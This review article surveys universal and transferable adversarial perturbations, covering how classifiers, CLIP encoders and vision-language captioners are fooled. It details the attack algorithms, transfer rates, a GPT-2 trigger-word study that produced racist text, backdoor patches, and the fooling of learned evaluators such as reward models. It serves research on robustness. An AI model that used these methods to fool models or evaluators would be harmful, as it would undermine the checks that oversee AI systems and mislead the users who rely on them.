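# Universal and Transferable Adversarial Perturbations

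## What universal and transferable perturbations are

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small, fixed change that makes a trained classifier give a different answer when added to most inputs. A transferable perturbation is one that an attacker finds using one model and that also fools a different model. Both belong to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can still alter the label. The two properties matter most to an attacker with little access. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a patch on roadside infrastructure without knowing which model a passing car runs. The patch would have to work on many camera views and on more than one model.

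### Classifiers, boundaries and norms

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes one score for each class. It labels x with the class that has the highest score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so d is 150,528. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores tie, and the label changes when an input crosses it.

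The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so an l-infinity limit of 10 lets every pixel value change by up to 10. The budget is the largest size an experiment allows. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the universal kind, used budgets of 2,000 in l2 and 10 in l-infinity, on images whose norms averaged about 50,000 and 250.

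Every input also has a minimal perturbation, r(x), the shortest change in l2 norm that alters its label. The length of r(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary. r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest walk to a straight road meets the road, so its direction is the boundary normal at that point. Much of the later theory is about whether the normals near different images point in similar directions.

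### Finding a perturbation

Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. The gradient at x is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one coordinate increases. A one-step gradient attack computes the gradient once and moves every coordinate by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the perturbation is ε · sign(gradient). An iterated attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and trims the total perturbation back to the budget. Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs, with their correct labels, to the model's training data.

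An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label to any other, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates the difference with a face-recognition system at the door of a secure building. An intruder needs the system to mistake them for somebody with access, not for a random stranger. Untargeted success can be trivial. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack that swaps the two counts as much as one that turns a dog into an aeroplane. Most success rates in this literature are untargeted, which makes them easier to achieve.

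### Generality across inputs and across models

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a vector v universal for a classifier if its norm stays within the budget and adding v to a randomly drawn natural input changes the classifier's label with probability at least 1 − δ. The fooling rate is the probability that the label changes from the classifier's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

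To test transfer, an attacker finds a perturbation on one model, the source, and tries it on another, the target. The transfer rate is the share of perturbations successful on the source that also succeed on the target. Papers differ in what they count, so their percentages are not always comparable. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, reports the target's error on all the perturbed images, whether or not they fooled the source.

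Universality and transferability do not imply each other. Wang and colleagues used a one-step attack on the network ResNet-50 to compute a separate perturbation for each image, and these perturbations fooled a different network, VGG-16, on 54.6% of images. They transferred between networks, but perturbations made for a single image do poorly on other images. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the perturbation for one randomly chosen image to the other images, it fooled the network on far fewer of them than a universal perturbation of comparable size did.

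A backdoor trigger is the clearest case of a perturbation that works across inputs but need not transfer between models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes in its taxonomy of attacks how an attacker can paste a small patch onto some of the training images and relabel them. The trained model then assigns the attacker's label to any image that carries the patch, but there is no reason to expect the patch to work on a second model trained on clean data. Ordinary universal perturbations transfer partially. One that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of its predicted labels, and between 39% and 46% of the predicted labels of five other networks.

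### Universal vectors and universal directions

A linear classifier with two classes shows a limit on what one fixed vector can do. It assigns label A when the score w · x + b is positive and B when it is negative. The boundary is flat, so its normal is w everywhere. Subtracting a positive multiple of w from every input lowers every score by the same amount. Inputs of class A that are close enough to the boundary cross it, but inputs of class B move farther from it. If the classes are equally common, no fixed vector along w can fool the classifier on more than half of the inputs.

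*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a universal vector from a universal direction. A direction v only needs either x + v or x − v to change the label, so the attacker may choose the sign for each input. In the two-class linear case, w is a universal direction that fools both classes, given a large enough budget.

In an early experiment, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and attacked it with the one-step method. Against a linear classifier, this attack always produces the same pattern, sign(w), where w is the classifier's weight vector, and only the pattern's sign depends on the true digit. With a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. If the sign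 had been the same for every image, the pattern could have fooled only the 3s or only the 7s.

The limit is looser when there are more classes. A vector that pushes every input towards one label fails only on inputs that already have that label, which make up a thousandth of the total if there are a thousand equally common classes. But a theorem that guarantees a universal direction is still weaker than one that guarantees a universal vector.

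### Why random noise is weak

A classifier that fails under one small change is not fragile in every direction, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to the normal of its decision boundary. If we rotate the axes so that the unit normal is the first axis, the cosine of the angle between the normal and a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 for d = 10,000.

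If the boundary is roughly flat, only about 1% of a random perturbation's length is perpendicular to it, and half the time that part points away from the boundary. To cross, the perturbation has to be about √d times as long as r(x). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put that length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, which implies a minimal perturbation of around 50. Their universal perturbations have a length of 2,000, about 40 times as long as a perturbation fitted to one image and a tenth as long as the random noise needed to cross the boundary. On the CaffeNet network, a random vector of length 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of that length changed 85%.

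The l-infinity norm gives the same ratio, about √d. If the entries of w have average magnitude m, the perturbation ε · sign(w) shifts a linear score by ε·m·d, because every coordinate moves the score in the same direction. With random signs, most of these contributions cancel, and the shift is only on the order of ε·m·√d.

In experiments, random noise has done much less damage than fitted perturbations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable to a person, yet about half were still classified correctly. Fitted perturbations about a sixteenth of that size caused every digit to be misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave little protection against the one-step attack. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the attack's inputs,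 while two networks trained on random noise within the same budget misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

### The first observations, 2013 and 2014

Similar attacks predate deep learning. According to NIST, researchers had shown by 2004 that they could get messages past linear spam filters, and in 2013 Battista Biggio's group developed gradient-based attacks independently of Szegedy's group. Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer when they tested their expectation that the exact form of a minimal perturbation was a random result of one training run.

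Researchers split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different numbers of units on the first half, and a third network with the same layout as one of those two on the second half. For each test image and each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a wrong label. The perturbations' average size was about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

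At that size, the perturbations transferred only slightly. Those made for the first network caused 26.2% error on its sibling, which was trained on the same half of the data, and 5.9% on the network trained on the other half, where random noise of similar size caused 2.4%. When the researchers scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1 per pixel, error rose to 98% on the sibling and 43% on the network from the other half, while noise of the new size still caused less than 3%. A minimal perturbation stops just past the source model's decision boundary, so it is a poor test of whether another model has a boundary nearby. The gap between 98% and 43% suggests that shared training data explains much of the transfer, but not all of it.

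Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that if these pockets came from each network's own irregularities, they should differ from one network to the next. They proposed that networks behave almost linearly in their inputs, because designers choose components that are easy to train, and those tend to be close to linear. A near-linear model errs along whole directions because the effects of small changes to each input add up to ε·m·d. Separately trained models learn similar weights when they learn the same task, so they err along similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues also inferred that if the direction matters more than the starting point, one perturbation should work on many images, two years before anyone published an algorithm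 for building universal perturbations.

They tested the idea by fooling a deep network, then showing the same images to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored examples and is much less linear. When the linear classifier and the deep network both erred, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the radial network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The higher agreement with the linear classifier fits the linear account, but 54.3% is still a lot for a much less linear model, and they concede that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

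Later work counts against the strict claim that a network is linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a network's output changes from one linear piece to another, and found more such changes along gradient-sign directions than along random ones. An image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie on different pieces. These results don't rule out the looser claim that models trained on the same task come to depend on similar directions, which is all that transfer requires.

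### Learned evaluators and two kinds of weakness

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose score is used to choose or reward something. Examples are a classifier that decides what passes a filter, a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and a value network that estimates a player's chances of winning from a position in a game. An adversarial attack is a search for inputs that such a model scores wrongly. Any other search for high scores may find the same inputs unintentionally.

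A systematic weakness is an error that recurs across many inputs or across separately trained models, while an idiosyncratic weakness is confined to one input or one trained model. Both terms need to specify inputs or models, because a backdoor is systematic across inputs but idiosyncratic to its model. The distinction matters in practice because a second evaluator can catch the first one's error only if it doesn't make the same error. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging models would remove their individual errors, using twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations designed against the whole group caused 91.1% error, and those designed against a single member still caused 87.9%. However, the twelve networks had the same design and training data, so the result is weak evidence about evaluators that differ more.

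It is also hard to tell from a transfer rate which kind of weakness a search has found, because the rate depends on the search as well as on the models. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, takes high transfer as a sign of fundamental vulnerabilities rather than weaknesses of one model. But in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the one-step attack that fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of images had succeeded on only 49.2% at its source model. An iterated attack with the same source and budget succeeded there on 99.6%, but fooled VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The data matter too. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) built a variant of MNIST on which perturbations fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. An account of transfer therefore has to explain when a search against a learned evaluator finds a weakness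 common to many inputs and models rather than a quirk of one.

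## Experiments that build one perturbation for most inputs

The early attacks by Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups fitted each perturbation to a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead searched directly for one perturbation that would work on most images. The networks they attacked are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use the group's algorithm as a baseline.

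### The original algorithm

The algorithm needs a trained classifier, a set X of images, a budget and a target fooling rate. The perturbation v starts at zero, and the algorithm goes through X one image at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If the label already differs from the classifier's original prediction, skip to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push, in l2 norm, that takes the perturbed image over a decision boundary, and add that push to v.
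3. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that doesn't. For an l2 budget this means shrinking v to the permitted length, and for an l-infinity budget it means trimming every coordinate to the limit.

After a full pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on X. It stops if the rate has reached the target, and otherwise goes through X again. It may need more than one pass because a push that fools one image can return an earlier image to its original label.

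Finding the exact smallest push in step 2 is impractical for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an approximation called DeepFool. It treats the boundaries as flat near the image, steps to the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. The overall algorithm accepts any vector within the budget that fools enough images, rather than looking for the smallest universal perturbation.

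They ran it on six networks trained on ImageNet. X contained 10,000 training images, ten from each class, and the test used the 50,000 images of the validation set, which played no part in the search. These are the fooling rates on the validation images:

| Network | l-infinity budget of 10 | l2 budget of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
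| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

In every case, the rate on new images was within 2.5 percentage points of the rate on X, so the perturbations were not specific to the images used to produce them.

A rough calculation shows how a perturbation would perform if it only memorised the images in X. The minimal perturbation for an ImageNet image has a length of about 50. Suppose that the boundaries were flat and that each image's boundary normal were perpendicular to all the others. A vector that pushes N images just to their boundaries would then have a length of 50·√N, so a length of 2,000 would be enough for 1,600 of the 10,000 images in X. On a new image, that vector would do no better than random noise of the same length. The real perturbation fooled CaffeNet about as often on new images as on X, and more than eight times as often as noise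 did. The normals near different images must therefore have a lot in common, which later measurements of their singular values confirm.

The algorithm's skipping and correcting also matter. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead added up the separate perturbations for the images in X and scaled the sum to the same length, the scaled sum fooled CaffeNet far less often than the algorithm's perturbation did.

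### Dominant labels and the variety of solutions

The algorithm has no target label, but its perturbations push images towards a small number of labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet, with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to the same label. The researchers called these labels dominant and guessed that they occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

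A later finding suggests a different explanation, in which the perturbation itself supplies the evidence for the new label. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which the perturbation dominated the network's output and the original image acted somewhat like random noise. On this account, a universal perturbation is more like a faint picture of the dominant label that the network recognises but people don't. The two explanations are compatible, since a faint pattern may also be able to trigger a label that is easy to reach from anywhere.

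Each network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X and ran the algorithm again, they got a different one. Five perturbations for GoogLeNet looked similar, but the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. They may still be related. Two random vectors with 150,528 coordinates would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even 0.05 would be far above chance. A defender who learns to recognise one perturbation still has to deal with the others.

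### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Most later methods drop the image-by-image pushes and treat the perturbation δ as something to train. They maximise

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with no coordinate of δ larger than ε,

where L is the loss, f is the model and yᵢ is the label that the model gives to the clean image xᵢ. The steps are those of an iterated attack, except that the attacker averages the gradient over a batch of images. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one image's gradient and to keep what the images share.

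The change made these attacks considerably stronger. Zhang and colleagues compared published methods on five convolutional networks, using an l-infinity budget of 10. The original algorithm fooled the networks on an average of 82.5% of images, the best earlier gradient method on 95.0%, and their own method on 95.9%. On VGG-19, the rate rose from 77.8% to 97.8%. The original fooling rates therefore depended on the search method as much as on the networks, and they understated how vulnerable the networks were.

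Zhang and colleagues make the model harder to fool while they train the perturbation δ. Before each update of δ, they slightly adjust the model's weights, and then the images, so that the model classifies the clean images with more confidence. They then update δ to raise the loss on the adjusted model and images, and restore the originals before the next batch. The adjustments grow larger as training goes on. This method beat the best earlier one by less than one percentage point with 10,000 images, but by about 12 with only 500. Training against small variations of the model seems to make up for some of the missing data.

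### Perturbations from a network's layers and weights

An attacker can also look for a universal perturbation by disturbing one hidden layer as much as possible, without using the decision boundary or the loss. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) took this approach in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, hoping that the disturbance would carry through to the label. They used the layer's Jacobian J(x), a matrix that gives the rate at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each input coordinate. A small perturbation δ changes the layer's output by about J(x)δ. For a single image, the best δ is therefore the top singular vector of J(x), which is the direction the matrix stretches most, with the sizes of input and output measured in suitable norms.

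To get one perturbation for many images, they stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one tall matrix and looked for the δ that this matrix stretches the most. The matrix for one layer of VGG-19 would have taken about 30 terabytes to store, so they used the power method, which only requires repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Software for training networks can compute these products without building the matrix.

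With an l-infinity size of 10, the best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. Layers close to the input generally worked better than later ones. The patterns looked like fields of edges, and some closely resembled published images of what activates GoogLeNet's edge-detecting units. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that their perturbations ruin a basic level of image processing by adding edges everywhere. If so, these perturbations may work by confusing the network, whereas stronger ones impose a label. In one example they examined at several perturbation sizes, the probability of the network's top label fell until it roughly equaled that of the second.

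How strongly a layer amplifies a perturbation only roughly predicts how often the perturbation changes the network's label. One layer of VGG-19 had a top singular value of 3,064 and gave a fooling rate of 52%, while an earlier layer with a value of 785 gave 60%.

Some methods use no images at all. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed perturbations from the weights alone, with a formula and no search. They made a copy of the network without its activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, and replaced its max-pooling with averaging. What remains is a linear function with one row of weights uᵢ for each class. The perturbation for class j is then

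ε · sign(average of the other rows − uⱼ),

which lowers the score of class j relative to the average of the others. There is one perturbation for each class, so the attacker has to know what an image shows, or else wish to stop the network from ever choosing a particular label. With ε at 10, the fooling rates on five ImageNet networks ranged from 34% to 52%, against 8% to 10% for random perturbations.

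Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each simplification lowered the success rate. On VGG-16, a perturbation based on a linear approximation around each image and aimed at the nearest other class succeeded on 99.4% of images. Aiming at the average of the other classes reduced this to 96.2%. Replacing the approximation around each image with the single linear copy reduced it to 46.0%. So the choice of target class hardly matters, but more than half of the attack's success depends on how the activation functions respond to the particular image. Success also varied widely between classes. On VGG-16, the attack fooled fewer than 20% of the images in 77 of the thousand classes, and more than 80% in 37 others.

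Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, give a reason to expect weights alone to be informative. Common non-linear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, never increase the distance between two inputs. Only the linear layers can amplify a perturbation, so the whole network can amplify it by at most the product of those layers' largest singular values. Yan and Tian computed the top singular vector of each linear layer and trained a single perturbation to align with these vectors as it passes through the network. When the attacker knew only half of the linear layers, the success rate fell by just 4%. The theorem is weaker evidence than the attack, because it sets an upper limit on amplification but does not guarantee that any perturbation comes close to that limit.

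Together with the gradient results, these experiments suggest that a substantial part of the universal weakness can be found from the weights alone, but that finding the rest requires images. On VGG-16, with the same budget, the formula's class-specific perturbations reached 46%, while a single trained perturbation reached 98%.

### Generators and evolutionary search

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce universal perturbations. This generator takes 100 random numbers and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker scales to the budget and adds to a batch of images. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the target network misclassify the images. The generator doesn't take the images as input, so it can't tailor a perturbation to any one of them.

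Different random numbers gave different perturbations. The structural similarity between two outputs, on a scale where 1 means identical, never rose above 0.8 during training. This variety did not make the perturbations less effective. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a generator for VGG-19 caused 66.6% error with varying random numbers and 66.1% with a fixed set. This supports the view that a network has a family of universal perturbations that another network can learn to sample from.

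On new ImageNet images, with an l-infinity budget of 10, the generator caused 77% to 88% error on three networks, slightly more than the original algorithm. Hayes and Danezis also tested an early data-free method that maximizes the network's internal activations. It caused 34% to 41% error. Error rates make an attack look stronger than fooling rates do, because they include images that the network misclassifies anyway. These networks already misclassified 22% to 29% of clean images, so the data-free method added only 11 to 15 percentage points.

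*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search, which needs only the model's outputs and so works when the attacker has no gradients. The search keeps a population of candidate perturbations and scores each one by how many images it makes the model misclassify, minus a penalty if its size exceeds a limit. High-scoring candidates become parents. Each offspring takes every pixel value from one parent or the other at random, and a few values then change at random. The size limit tightens with each generation.

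After 64 generations, ResNet-50's accuracy had fallen from 76.1% to 30.9%, and GoogLeNet's from 69.8% to 40.6%. These figures are hard to compare with the gradient results because the search was allowed to change a pixel by up to one standard deviation of its value across the images, typically several times the usual budget of 10. In the run that the paper illustrates, 52% of images were already misclassified in the first generation and only 55% in the last, while the noise became much fainter. The search had mostly made an already disruptive initial pattern less visible. This result is much weaker evidence of a shared direction than a perturbation within a tight budget would be.

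### Text and image captions

A universal attack on a language model is usually a fixed string of words that the attacker adds to any input, because text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Eric Wallace's group found trigger words that could make the language model GPT-2 produce racist text when placed before an input.

Parekh's own experiments use BLIP, a 2022 model that writes captions for images. BLIP divides an image into 577 patches. Using 20 photographs and full access to the model, Parekh found the patches that most often received high attention, and trained one pattern covering those patches to make BLIP write "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. A pattern on seven patches, 1.2% of the image, produced the chosen caption on 94% to 96% of new images. With three patches, the success rate ranged from 14% for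 "bulbs" to 80% for "bottle". Each test set had only 50 images. The seven patches are also visible, because the attack limits how many patches change but not how much each one changes.

Universal perturbations also exist for models that take several images at once. The attack in *LAMP* (2026) targets the language model in such systems and places no constraints on the image encoder. According to the paper, the attack applies to several open systems, including LLaVA, VILA and Mantis, because their language models have similar designs.

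### Vision transformers and CLIP encoders

The original experiments used only convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch draw on information from the others. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have shown limitations on transformers. Under the evolutionary search, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 also lost less of its accuracy (28%) than the convolutional ResNet-50 (59%).

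The way a model is trained also affects how much a universal perturbation reduces its accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels with seven models trained on the same images without labels, mostly of the same design. Under universal perturbations, the labelled model lost 50% of its accuracy. Among the others, the loss ranged from 38% for MoCoV3 to 50% for SwAV, though an older version of MoCo lost 77%. Training without labels therefore doesn't remove the weakness, and other details of the training method can matter more than whether labels were used.

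The largest recent study concerns CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings an image's embedding close to its caption's. A user can classify images without further training by writing a caption for each class and choosing the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Many systems that answer questions about images contain a CLIP image encoder, so a perturbation that works on CLIP may affect all of them.

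In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained one perturbation to make a perturbed image's embedding as different as possible from the original image's. They averaged this objective over ImageNet images and a pool of up to 64 source encoders. Computing gradients for all 64 at every step would be slow, so each step used only 16, favoring those the current perturbation had fooled least. The l-infinity budget was 12 on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly more than in the older experiments. They tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool, including five released by OpenAI, and measured the share of its original accuracy that each encoder lost.

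The nine encoders lost an average of 48.4% of their accuracy across eight image collections when the perturbation was trained on one encoder. The loss was 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. The nine encoders differ in design, size and training data, so this is strong evidence of a weakness common to CLIP models. The average somewhat overstates the perturbation's strength, because the three collections with the highest losses, from 88% to 98%, consist largely of small, low-resolution images, which probably contain less detail to compete with the perturbation. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have nearly the same ten classes, but the encoders lost 87.6% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.1% on STL-10, whose images are larger. On ImageNet the loss was 63.4%.

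Huang and colleagues then added the same perturbation to the inputs of four systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. Caption quality on a standard set of photographs fell by 64% for BLIP2, 53% for OpenFlamingo, 30% for LLaVA and 29% for MiniGPT-4. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same image encoder at the same resolution, so the difference between them must come from how they process the embedding. Systems built on the same encoder share its weakness, but some recover more of the image's content than others.

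Targeted perturbations were also effective. Huang and colleagues trained perturbations to bring every image close to a chosen sentence, then added that sentence to the encoders' possible labels. On average, the nine encoders chose it for 80.4% of images, and for 57.2% on ImageNet. A perturbation whose target sentence described a great white shark flying over a bridge led BLIP2 to describe a city at dusk as "a photo of a shark flying over a city".

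Dominant labels also appear in CLIP, though how strongly depends on the available labels. With the untargeted perturbation, one OpenAI encoder labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images as rays and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as ships. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the most common label was "jay", at only 18.0%. The most common label was "cheese factory" on a collection of scenes and "cheese plate" on a collection of dishes. To a person, the perturbation looks like buildings with fragments of lettering. The two cheese labels fit the idea that a universal perturbation is a faint picture of something, since the encoder seems to detect the same content in it regardless of the underlying image.

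The perturbation's content seems to come from the encoders, not the images used in the search. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with a different set of photographs, the average loss with a pool of 16 fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%. When they used encoders further trained on aerial photographs, the perturbation resembled aerial photographs, even if the search used ImageNet.

In these results, CLIP encoders are about as vulnerable to a perturbation made for other models as the networks of 2016 were to one made specifically for them, at a similar budget. The nine encoders date from 2021 to 2023, and the four systems built on such encoders date from 2023, so all are several generations older than the leading models of late 2026. Adversarial training gives partial protection. Two CLIP encoders trained to resist l-infinity perturbations lost only 13.4% and 6.6% of their accuracy to the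 64-encoder perturbation, but each lost about 96% to a visible universal patch, which has no l-infinity limit.

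## Experiments that carry perturbations from one model to another

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six universal perturbations on all six networks. In the table, each row is a source network, each column is a target network, and each entry is the fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images with an l-infinity budget of 10.

| Source | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
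|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

VGG-19's perturbation fooled every other network on at least 53% of images, while GoogLeNet's fooled the others on 39% to 46%. The lowest rate in the table is about four times the rate Gupta and colleagues measured for random perturbations with the same size limit.

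A high fooling rate on the source network doesn't predict good transfer. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, VGG-F's perturbation had the highest fooling rate on its own network but averaged only 50% on the others, while VGG-19's had the lowest on its own network and averaged 61% elsewhere. Similar design helped, since the perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 each fooled the other network on about 73% of images. But similarity alone doesn't explain transfer, because the rate can depend on the direction. VGG-16's perturbation fooled VGG-F on 63.4% of images, while VGG-F's fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1%.

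### Transfer between different learning methods

All six of those networks are convolutional and date from 2015 or earlier, so their shared errors might come from their shared construction. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five ways of learning to classify MNIST digits: a deep network; logistic regression, which is a linear classifier; a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples; a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels; and nearest neighbours, which assigns the label of the most similar training images.

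They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Perturbations transferred at rates above 94% between logistic regression models and at least 49% between deep networks. Transfer was weaker between models of the other three kinds.

They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images and tested whether perturbations made for one model would fool the others. Those made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine on 91.43% of images and the decision tree on 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source of the perturbations. A majority vote among the five models still erred on up to 44.14% of images. The results for different sources are not directly comparable, because the perturbations made for the decision tree were only about a tenth as large as the rest.

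Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, interpret transfer between methods as a sign that different algorithms extrapolate similar decision boundaries. The digit results support this best for logistic regression and the support vector machine, whose boundaries are both flat and so can't differ much. The deep network's resistance to transferred perturbations suggests that models trained on the same task don't always learn similar boundaries.

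### Any wrong label and a chosen wrong label

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive study of transfer on ImageNet. The study used three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and fitted a separate perturbation to each of 100 images that all five networks classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations made for one network caused the others to misclassify between 61% and 95% of the images.

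Targeted perturbations rarely transferred. Liu and colleagues gave each image a target label far in meaning from the true one. The source network assigned that label every time, but no other network assigned it to more than 4% of images. The target label appeared among another network's top five predictions for at most 10% of images.

An untargeted attack transfers if two networks start misclassifying the image at similar points, but a targeted attack also requires them to assign the same wrong label beyond those points. Liu and colleagues tested this by moving a photograph of an anemone fish step by step along VGG-16's gradient. All three ResNets first misclassified it as an orange. Farther along the gradient, their labels differed, even though the three have nearly the same design.

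The perturbations in this study had a root-mean-square change of about 23 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. For a standard image, this is an l2 length of roughly 8,900, more than four times that of the universal perturbations. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 fooled their source model but transferred poorly, like the minimal perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues.

Both studies are now dated, and the finding about chosen labels no longer holds for ordinary networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best targeted results came from L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to apply during the search. With ResNet-50 as the source and an l-infinity budget of 16, L2T produced the chosen label for 80.5% of images on VGG-16, 84.3% on the vision transformer Swin, and 41.5% on ViT, another vision transformer. The average was 78% across the seven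 standard networks not used in the search.

The results were different on a network defended with adversarial training, where L2T produced the chosen label on only 0.2% of images. Another method, OPS, reached 45.2% on that network but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. A method's success against one kind of target therefore may not predict its success against another.

### How researchers count transfers

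Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability:

P(target errs on the perturbed input, given that both models are right on the clean input and the source errs on the perturbed one).

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) also divides by the number of successes on the source, but doesn't require the target to have classified the input correctly before the attack. Other researchers use a joint probability, the share of all inputs on which the attack fools both models. Wang and colleagues use the target's error on all the perturbed images.

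Suppose two models misclassify the same 200 of 1,000 clean images. An attack fools the source on 400 of the other 800, and half of those 400 also fool the target. The conditional rate is 50% and the joint rate is 20%. If the target still misclassifies the original 200, its error on the perturbed images is 40%. If a stronger attack fools the source on all 800, and half of those also fool the target, the conditional rate stays at 50%, but the joint rate doubles to 40% and the error rises to 60%.

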